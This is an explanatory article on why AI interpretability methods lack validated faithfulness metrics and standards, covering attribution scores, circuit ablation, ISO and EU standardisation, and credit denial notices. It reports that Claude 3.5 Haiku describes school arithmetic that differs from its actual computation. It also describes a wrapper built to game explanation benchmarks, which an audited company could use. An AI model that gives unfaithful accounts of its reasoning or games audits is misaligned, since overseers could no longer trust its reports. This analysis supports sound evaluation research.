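# Missing Validated Metrics and Technical Standards for AI Interpretability Methods

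## What interpretability methods claim and what it takes to validate a measurement

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output, or what computation goes on inside it. Laws and technical standards usually call this "explainability". The field exists because nobody writes out the rules that a language model follows. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and the model learns its own strategies for solving problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

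An interpretability method produces a claim about a model that may be false, which matters most when someone acts on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. If a model made the decision, an interpretability method could generate those reasons. If the reasons given played no part in the decision, the applicant has received a false statement, quite possibly without anyone at the lender knowing. Researchers have devised many scores for checking explanations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no widely accepted standard for evaluation. No published technical standard sets a pass mark either.

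### Three kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. If a model classifies the film review "dull plot, superb acting" as positive, an attribution might give "superb" a large positive score, "dull" a smaller negative one, and the other words scores near zero. A common version for images is the saliency map, which estimates how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. Attributions are fast to compute and widely used, but they indicate only which words or pixels mattered, not what the model did with them.

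A *circuit* is a subset of a model's internal components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a particular behaviour. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers containing attention heads that carry information from one position in the text to another. A transformer given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C, because C followed B earlier. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this behaviour to two kinds of attention head working together. One copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next position, so the position of C also contains information about B. The other, called the induction head, matches the final B against this copied information, which leads it to C. The claim is that these heads and the link between them produce the behaviour, and that the rest of the network contributes little.

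*Sparse autoencoders* deal with a different difficulty, which is that a single neuron inside a model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's internal signals in a more legible form. If *h* is the list of numbers at some point inside the model, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

*h* ≈ *Dz*,

where *D* is a large dictionary of patterns and *z* gives the amount of each pattern. The training objective adds a penalty for the gap between *h* and *Dz* to a penalty for the size of the entries in *z*, and the second penalty pushes nearly all of those entries to zero. The patterns are the "features". A person, or another language model, then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. If the passages all concern one breed of dog, the feature might become the "borzoi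 detector". That label bundles together two claims: that the pattern goes with borzois, and that the model makes use of the pattern in its later computation. Reading the passages supports only the claim about borzois.

Researchers mostly test claims about use by *ablation*, which means replacing part of the input or the internal signals and seeing what happens to the output. With A B C A B, an experimenter could overwrite the copying head's output and check whether the model still predicts C. The replacement can be zeros, an average over many inputs, or the values from a run on a different input, and the choice can affect the result. The rest of the network may never have received zeros there during training, whereas values from a nearly identical input change little except the information in question.

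Experimenters can also ablate in reverse, overwriting everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Part of the trouble is that many behaviours run along several redundant pathways, so ablating one component may change the output very little even though the model had been relying on it.

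### Faithful, complete and plausible

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They criticized many researchers for conflating the two, often without naming either. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation beside it, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

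A language model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and found parallel pathways, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When a user asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in school, in which the one is carried. That explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is sound, but it does not describe the computation that the researchers found. The evidence for the parallel pathways also comes from an interpretability method, so the verdict on the model's explanation can only be as reliable as that method. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that the reasoning a language model writes out before answering can be a valid derivation without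 being the process that generated the answer, and can omit factors that affected the result.

*Completeness* is the degree to which an explanation accounts for all the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A lender's notice that cites low income may be faithful, if income did count against the applicant, and still leave out a postcode that counted for more. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors treat completeness as a synonym for faithfulness. Those who distinguish the two define completeness differently for each kind of method. The distinction is useful because incompleteness does the most harm when an analyst reports finding nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. That report could be accurate even if there is such a circuit in the other 70%.

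### Why there is no answer key

A teacher can mark a spelling test against a list of correct spellings. To check an explanation the same way, a researcher would need to already know the model's real reasons, which are what the interpretability method is meant to find.

People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Asking whether the explanation gives good reasons for the answer does not test faithfulness, because a model can reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and a faithful explanation would report them. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs better does not test it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words as "important" when the model is right and random punctuation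 marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so get better at telling good answers from bad, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Only indirect evidence remains, such as the results of ablation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions, so the conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

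More effort does not reliably settle the matter. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of the algorithm learned by networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed the first account in 2023. In 2024 another team argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that incorporated them. This was rigorous work on a narrow mathematical task, about as favourable a setting as the field has.

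There may also be no single correct answer. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of a model's mechanism have an objective ground truth, since several descriptions at different levels of detail may fit all the observations. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that "faithfulness" refers to one relation between explanation and model but leaves some choices open, such as which altered inputs to compare with the original, and that each metric makes those choices differently. If they are right, better instruments will not remove all of the disagreement between metrics, and someone will still have to decide what a given use of explanations requires.

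Researchers can partly work around the lack of known correct answers by building a mechanism or hidden behaviour into a model and checking whether a method finds it. This *known-answer test* lets them mark the method right or wrong, but only on a model built or altered for the test. Applying the result to an ordinary model requires a further argument.

### What makes a metric validated

A cook's thermometer has *validity*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure: it responds to the temperature of the meat and not to, for example, its moisture. It also has *reliability*, because two cooks who test the same chicken get about the same number. The manufacturer has measured its error, perhaps a degree either way, by testing it on things of known temperature, such as ice water. The usual threshold for poultry is 74 °C because salmonella dies almost at once at that temperature.

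A measurement can be reliable without being valid. If a cook always pushes the meat thermometer through to the roasting tin, the readings will be consistent, but they will give the temperature of the tin instead of the meat.

Scores for explanations have problems on each count. A common test of an attribution deletes the highly scored words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. But the deletions leave garbled text unlike anything in the training data, and the garbling may cause some of the fall. If so, the score partly measures something other than faithfulness. Reliability is easier to examine. An analyst can repeat the work with a different random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased input, and a second analyst can repeat it from scratch. Shanklin and colleagues point out that even good reliability would not show that a metric measures the right thing, because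 a reliable metric can still specify the wrong requirement.

Error is the hardest to estimate because it is the distance from the true value, which is usually unavailable. Known-answer tests are the closest thing the field has to a physical reference point, such as the ice water used to calibrate a thermometer.

Barez and colleagues concede that the cut-offs in their proposed evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration. It is hard to justify passing a circuit that recovers 80% of a behaviour and failing one that recovers 75%. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and that the field should work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. This seems right, but a court and a programmer looking for a bug will need different degrees of faithfulness, so a defensible threshold probably has to be set for a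 specific use.

### From a metric to a certificate

A metric published in a research paper must go through several more steps before a regulator or customer can rely on it. In an established field, the metric becomes a *test method*, which is a written procedure precise enough that separate laboratories can follow it and expect the same result. A committee adopts the method in a standard, usually alongside a requirement that the product must meet. An independent assessor, whose competence another body has checked, then tests the product and issues a certificate if it passes.

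Most of the international documents come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Neither employs a staff of experts to decide what the standards should contain. National standards bodies take part through technical committees, and a joint subcommittee known as SC 42 handles AI. The documents differ in standing, and ISO distinguishes three types that matter here:

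- A *technical report* informs. It may hold survey data, experimental results or an account of the state of the art.
- A *technical specification* covers work still under technical development, or a subject on which the members cannot yet agree a full standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and feedback, and may later turn it into a standard. The ISO/IEC (2025) document on explainability, TS 6254, is one of these.
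- An *International Standard* is the full form. It can set out a test method, a code of practice or a system for managing an organisation, among other things.

European law also provides for *harmonised standards*. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, a recognised standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes them at the Commission's request, and their references must be published in the EU's Official Journal. If a product complies with a standard cited there, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes it as shifting the burden of proof, because public authorities must show that the product does not comply. Using the standard is voluntary, and a company may demonstrate compliance by other means. A European technical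 report, such as the draft *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists immature evaluation among the reasons AI is difficult to standardise.

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. *Conformity assessment* is the general term for checking a product against requirements, and the provider may sometimes do it alone. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines *certification* as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. In *accreditation*, an accreditation body confirms that a certification body or laboratory works to international standards. In Europe, each member state has one national accreditation body, according to European Accreditation, their association.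 Accreditation is not always compulsory, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the decision to the certification body.

Some standards cannot support certification. ISO 26000 gives organisations guidance on social responsibility, and the American National Standards Institute's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010) warned that any certification to ISO 26000 would be a misuse of the standard. A certifier needs requirements that a product can pass or fail, which for explanations means a test of faithfulness with a defensible threshold. Without such a test, a certifier could still assess how a company manages its AI under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, but the company could earn that certificate even if its explanations were wrong.

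## Feature attributions: three faithfulness scores that contradict one another

The deletion test for feature attributions has many variants, each with its own formula. A researcher can delete the highest-ranked words, keep only those words, or alter the input in some other way. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are among the best-known variants, and they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

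### What each score rewards

Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output it gave on input *x*, such as the probability it assigned to "positive" for a film review. Let *φ* be the list of numbers in an attribution. A *rationale* *R* lists the features that supposedly mattered, without numbers. Researchers often make one from the top few features of an attribution.

*Infidelity*, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, treats the attribution as a forecast. If the word "superb" has a value of 0.2, then removing it should lower the model's score by 0.2. The researcher chooses a kind of change *I* to make to the input (removing one word at random, for example), makes many such changes, and computes

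infidelity = average of [ *φ*·*I* − ( *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*) ) ]²

The attribution predicts that the score will fall by *φ*·*I*, and the actual fall is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*). Lower infidelity is better because it means the attribution's predictions are more accurate.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales, as part of a benchmark of seven language datasets:

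sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale. Lower scores are better, so the metric favours rationales that can support the answer by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, and higher scores are better because they indicate that the model relies on the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness "an open question" and declined to favour any one metric.

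Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree even in a very small model, such as one with three input features, A, B and C. The model's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if A or B is present (having both adds nothing more), and rises by 0.3 if C is present, so it is 0.9 with all three. The two explanations to compare are A alone and C alone.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
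|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| {C} | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

Sufficiency ranks {A} above {C}, because A alone takes the score to 0.6 while C alone takes it only to 0.4. Comprehensiveness gives the opposite ranking, because the model can replace A with B but has no replacement for C. The two faithfulness scores disagree because they measure different things, not because of measurement error; the whole model fits in one sentence and the arithmetic is exact.

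Infidelity also depends on which changes the researcher makes to the input. If the researcher removes one feature at a time, the model's score falls by 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, so an attribution of (0, 0, 0.3) is perfect. If the researcher removes all three at once, the model's score falls by 0.8, but that attribution predicts a fall of only 0.3. An attribution of (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which splits the credit between A and B, correctly predicts the fall of 0.8 but wrongly predicts a fall of 0.25 when A or B is removed alone. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* showed that many existing explanation methods each minimise infidelity under some choice of changes, so a low infidelity means little to a reader who does not know which changes were made.

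Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three scores can rank attributions in opposite orders. Their example has four features and a model score that goes up to 20 and never falls when a feature is added. They compare three attributions, measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and take the top two features of each attribution as its rationale.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
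|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each score ranks a different explanation first. An auditor asked which of the three explanations was most faithful could therefore defend any answer by choosing the score that favors it. The proof shows that reversals are possible but doesn't estimate how common they are on real models.

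### A history of tests and of doubts about them

Researchers have worried about how to judge attributions for most of the past decade, and at first they mainly criticised judging them by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down. This destroys what the model has learned, so a map that explains the model should change. The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM did not, however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps that did not change also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model.

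A second check used models trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise their training data. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for an explanation of a model that had learned to recognise digits.

These checks can rule out a method, but they do not measure how faithful a method is if it passes. Even a failure in one setting may not rule the method out in others. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) argues that a failure can reflect one combination of method, network and task, because some network architectures produce explanation-like pictures even with random weights. Such a failure does not show that the method ignores the weights in every setting.

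Deletion tests had a different problem, which was that they garble the inputs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, and a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

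In a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", the researcher deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall gives the attribution a better score. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than picking pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

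Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining means testing a different model from the one the attribution explained. In the A, B and C example, a model retrained without A would use B, and its accuracy might not fall at all, even if the original model had relied on A. Hooker and colleagues suggest repeating the test at several levels of deletion, so that accuracy drops visibly once the last redundant feature is removed.

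ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the model, so it cannot make a map more informative about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because a blurred map leads ROAR to delete solid patches instead of scattered pixels. In a comparison on bird photographs that used no information about the model, deleting one random block covering half of the image cut retrained accuracy to about 28%, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels left it at about 71%.

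*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested the metrics rather than the explanations, using methods from psychometrics, the study of how to test people. It measured whether a metric ranks explanation methods the same way from one image to the next. The statistic it used, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 if the ranking never changes and 0 if it is random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The best value found was 0.48. The rankings also changed with the colour that replaced the deleted pixels and with the order of deletion. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking that came from deleting the most relevant first, and put the edge detector among the top scorers.

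They tested one network on one set of small images, and they present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong. Low agreement between images can also reflect real differences between methods. One method might explain pictures of frogs better and another pictures of trucks, and alpha does not separate such differences from noise. Either way, the average ranking may not hold for a particular image, so it gives little reassurance to someone who wants to rely on the explanation of a single decision.

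The strongest attack came from Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The attack works because a film review with words missing is easy to tell from a whole one. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether the text is a whole review, only a rationale, or what remains after the rationale is removed. The program passes whole reviews to the original classifier, but reports full confidence in the answer for a rationale and none for the remaining text.

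On whole reviews, the predictions and explanations stayed the same, but comprehensiveness for one explanation method rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, rationales made of randomly chosen words scored 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best real method scored without it. Sufficiency rose much less on the film reviews because the original classifier was already about 86% confident when it was given only the rationale, which left little room for improvement. On a dataset of yes/no questions, sufficiency rose by 0.20 on average.

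Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a later metric meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. They only had to list the ten words in each review most typical of the predicted label, using no other information about the classifier.

The wrapped model does lose confidence when the rationale is missing, so its comprehensiveness score is accurate, but the score describes the model's behavior on texts that no user would ever submit. Researchers comparing methods may have no reason to build such a wrapper, but a company being audited does, and it could build one without changing any prediction its customers see.

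### Disagreement without error

Much of this work treats the metrics as poor instruments for measuring one thing. Shanklin and colleagues, who trace the disagreement to choices that the concept leaves open, break a faithfulness score down into three of them. The designer chooses which *comparisons* to make between the original input and altered ones, an *assessment rule* for what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and an *aggregation rule* for combining the results into one number. In symbols,

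faithfulness = aggregate over comparisons [ assessment of each comparison ]

They rewrite eight published metrics in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Four of the eight show how the choices vary:

| Score | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs altered by a chosen kind of change | Squared gap between the predicted and actual fall in the score | Average |
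| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | How little the score falls | None needed (one comparison) |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | How far the score falls | None needed (one comparison) |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The actual fall, paired with the total attribution of the replaced features | Correlation |

Measurements of one concept may disagree for several reasons. People may dispute the concept itself, as they do with fairness. They may agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect instruments. Or they may share a concept that does not yet specify what to measure, such as the size of a city. Two people can disagree, without either being mistaken, about which of two cities is larger because one counts residents and the other counts square kilometres.

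Shanklin and colleagues place faithfulness in this last group. Everyone whose metric they examine agrees that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a rationale leaves that claim unspecified. {A} might mean "A is enough to support this answer" or "this answer depends on A", and in the small model above {A} does much better under the first reading. An attribution might be a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or only a way of choosing the top few features. An explanation has no definite accuracy until someone settles which claim it makes.

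This is persuasive for the metrics they study, but the conclusion depends partly on which metrics they chose. Their framework admits only scores that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and circuit scores, which alter the model's internal components. Someone could hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation actually uses the features it names. That would be a dispute about what faithfulness means, which Shanklin and colleagues accept is possible. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

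The argument also does not remove the measurement problems. Garbled text can distort comprehensiveness scores even when there are good reasons for choosing that metric. The colour that replaces a deleted pixel may be part of the question, if the explanation is supposed to contrast the image with a particular alternative, or it may be a technical detail that adds error. Shanklin and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

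### What a credit denial notice settles

If the concept leaves choices open, the setting in which people use the explanation might settle them. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", but it does not prescribe a method for finding those reasons.

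In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which factors a rejection notice names, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. It starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve and switches the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values. After each switch, it records the change in the predicted risk of default, measured in log-odds. A factor's effect can depend on the order of the switches, so the procedure averages it over all possible orders. This average is known as a Shapley value. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a version of faithfulness correlation, so the bank's procedure contains an implicit standard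 of faithfulness.

They examine two of the choices in that standard. One is the reference applicant, which the law helps a lender choose. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who only just qualified. Congress also meant the notices to help applicants see where they fell short, which favours the same comparison. One of the regulation's two example methods uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so a lender could cite the official text in support of either. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference applicant who only just qualified, although its published illustration uses one at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

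The other choice is how to treat factors that act together, and the setting does not determine it. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of existing credit. Together these raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

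Ranking factors by what would happen if the applicant fixed each one alone does not solve the problem. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither factor any weight. The same thing happened with A and B in the small model, where removing either feature alone changed nothing. The regulation does not specify how to treat joint effects. It requires lenders only to name the principal reasons, not to explain how each one counted against the applicant.

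Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment and aggregation rules to future work. Their setting has a statute, an official commentary and a legislative history going back to the 1970s, yet this context supports only one choice fairly well. It leaves a second open and has not yet been applied to the rest. Most uses of explanations have much less law to guide these choices.

### What this means for a general standard

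The problem of choosing a metric is larger than three formulas suggest, because many more exist. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed metrics that can be computed without human judges. They found 362 publications that had introduced more than 400 metrics or variants, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly address fidelity, their term for faithfulness, and three more do so in part. They found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity. Few metrics of any kind came with a clear threshold for a good explanation, and they leave setting practical thresholds to future research.

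A single pass mark would be hard to defend. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the highlighted inputs are removed, so it cannot exceed the model's original confidence. If a standard required 0.7, every explanation of a prediction made with 60% confidence would fail, however faithful it was. Redundant inputs cause the same problem. In the small model, {A} scores 0 on comprehensiveness even though A alone can supply more than half of the final score.

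A common recommendation is to use several metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises researchers to choose diverse metrics and report where they disagree, and Dembinsky and colleagues add that comparing an explanation with a random one is informative even without a threshold. This is good advice for research, but a certifier has to reach a single decision and needs a rule for explanations that pass on sufficiency and fail on comprehensiveness. Any such rule gives one metric priority, so the certifier still has to choose between them. Dembinsky and colleagues also report that there is no consensus on how to combine metrics.

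The argument that context can settle the choice of metric is therefore partly right. A general standard could not set one metric and one threshold for every use of attributions, but it could require a provider to state what it claims its explanations show, which comparisons test that claim, how it assesses and combines the results, and why those choices suit the use. An assessor could check that the statement was complete and the calculation correct. Separate documents for particular uses, such as credit denials, would then have to set the metric and the threshold. Laws that require explanations in many sectors, as the EU's do, would need many such documents.

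The provider should not choose the metric alone after seeing the results. A company whose explanations look like {A} could report sufficiency, one whose explanations look like {C} could report comprehensiveness, and both could give a plausible justification. A regulator or standards committee would need to choose the metric before testing begins. It would also have to show that the metric gives repeatable results on the models in question and that a company could not raise its score with a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built.

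## The indirect object circuit: how a faithfulness score can prefer the worse explanation

Unlike attribution metrics, which alter a model's input, circuit scores depend on ablating, or replacing, signals inside the model. The choice of replacement values can change a circuit's faithfulness score and which of two circuits scores higher. Much of the evidence for this comes from one small circuit, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe as the most studied in any language model.

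### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

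Their main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

The published circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Three groups carry out the main steps:

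- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to turn the next heads' attention away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups help detect the repeated name, and a few "negative name-mover" heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident. Wang and colleagues found the seventh group by accident when they knocked out all the name-mover heads at once to check for missing copies. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally do little of the copying, had taken it over. The researchers called these heads backup name movers and added eight of them to the circuit.

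### Three criteria for a good circuit

Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average logit difference, and *F*(*C*) the average after the researcher knocks out every head outside circuit *C*. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.

The circuit scored 3.10 against the model's 3.56. The gap is 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

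*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| is small for every subset *K* of *C*.

*Minimality* requires every head *v* in the circuit to matter in at least one situation:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)| is large for some subset *K* of *C*.

Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. That is a lenient threshold for a "large" effect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

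Completeness is needed because a faithful circuit can omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. Removing that sub-circuit from both the proposed circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the proposed circuit is now empty but the model still answers correctly. Inputs A and B caused the same problem for attributions.

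The researcher does not know in advance which removal will expose a missing part, so the definition of completeness covers every subset. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, each needing its own runs over the test sentences, and every additional head doubles the number. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only a sample. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The search showed that this circuit is incomplete, but a circuit with no large gap on any sampled subset could still be incomplete.

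Some later work uses "complete" for a much weaker test. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a circuit is complete if removing it damages the model about as much as removing everything. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this checks only the case where *K* is the whole circuit. It would catch the missing twin in the example above, but it doesn't test the other roughly 67 million subsets, including the kind the greedy search found.

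Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would favor the simpler one. Yet it omits heads that the model demonstrably falls back on, and removing random sets or whole groups of heads readily showed that it was incomplete. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Faithfulness compares only total performance, so the effects of omitting heads that help and heads that hinder may partly cancel out.

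### What replaces the rest of the model

A researcher usually scores a circuit in four steps:

1. Run the intact model on a test sentence and record its logit difference.
2. Choose replacement values for the signals outside the circuit: zeros, averages, or the values from a run on another sentence (called *resampling*).
3. Run the model on the test sentence again, overwriting the outside signals with the replacements. The circuit's own components compute as usual from whatever reaches them.
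4. Express the new logit difference as a percentage of the original.

Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They computed a separate average for each template. Each average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is. They did not replace anything in the MLP layers, which sit between the layers of attention heads, so their score gives little information about what those layers do.

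Miller and colleagues counted six choices in this procedure:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to cut components or the connections between them
- which replacement values to use
- whether to replace signals at every word or only at some
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it to a damaged run
- whether to alter the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the procedure. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score was lower when they replaced signals with resampled values instead of averages, and when they replaced signals at every word instead of only where the circuit specifies. The published 87% became more than 100% under some combinations and less than 0% under others. A score above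 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a negative score means it scores the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, and the version of the test that best matches this description gave a median well above 100%.

TheZfaithfulness score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 ÷ 2.5, or 90%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first.

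Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extremes to the formula, which divides by a number close to zero when the full model shows little effect. This explains the outliers, but Miller and colleagues also found wide variation in the middle half of the sentences. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

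Procedures sometimes disagree without any of them being wrong. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection appears unnecessary under resampling, which preserves this information, but essential when its values are replaced with zeros, which removes it. An earlier study had treated the circuit needed under zeros as correct, and three automatic search methods had failed to recover it fully. All three perfectly recovered the circuit needed under resampling.

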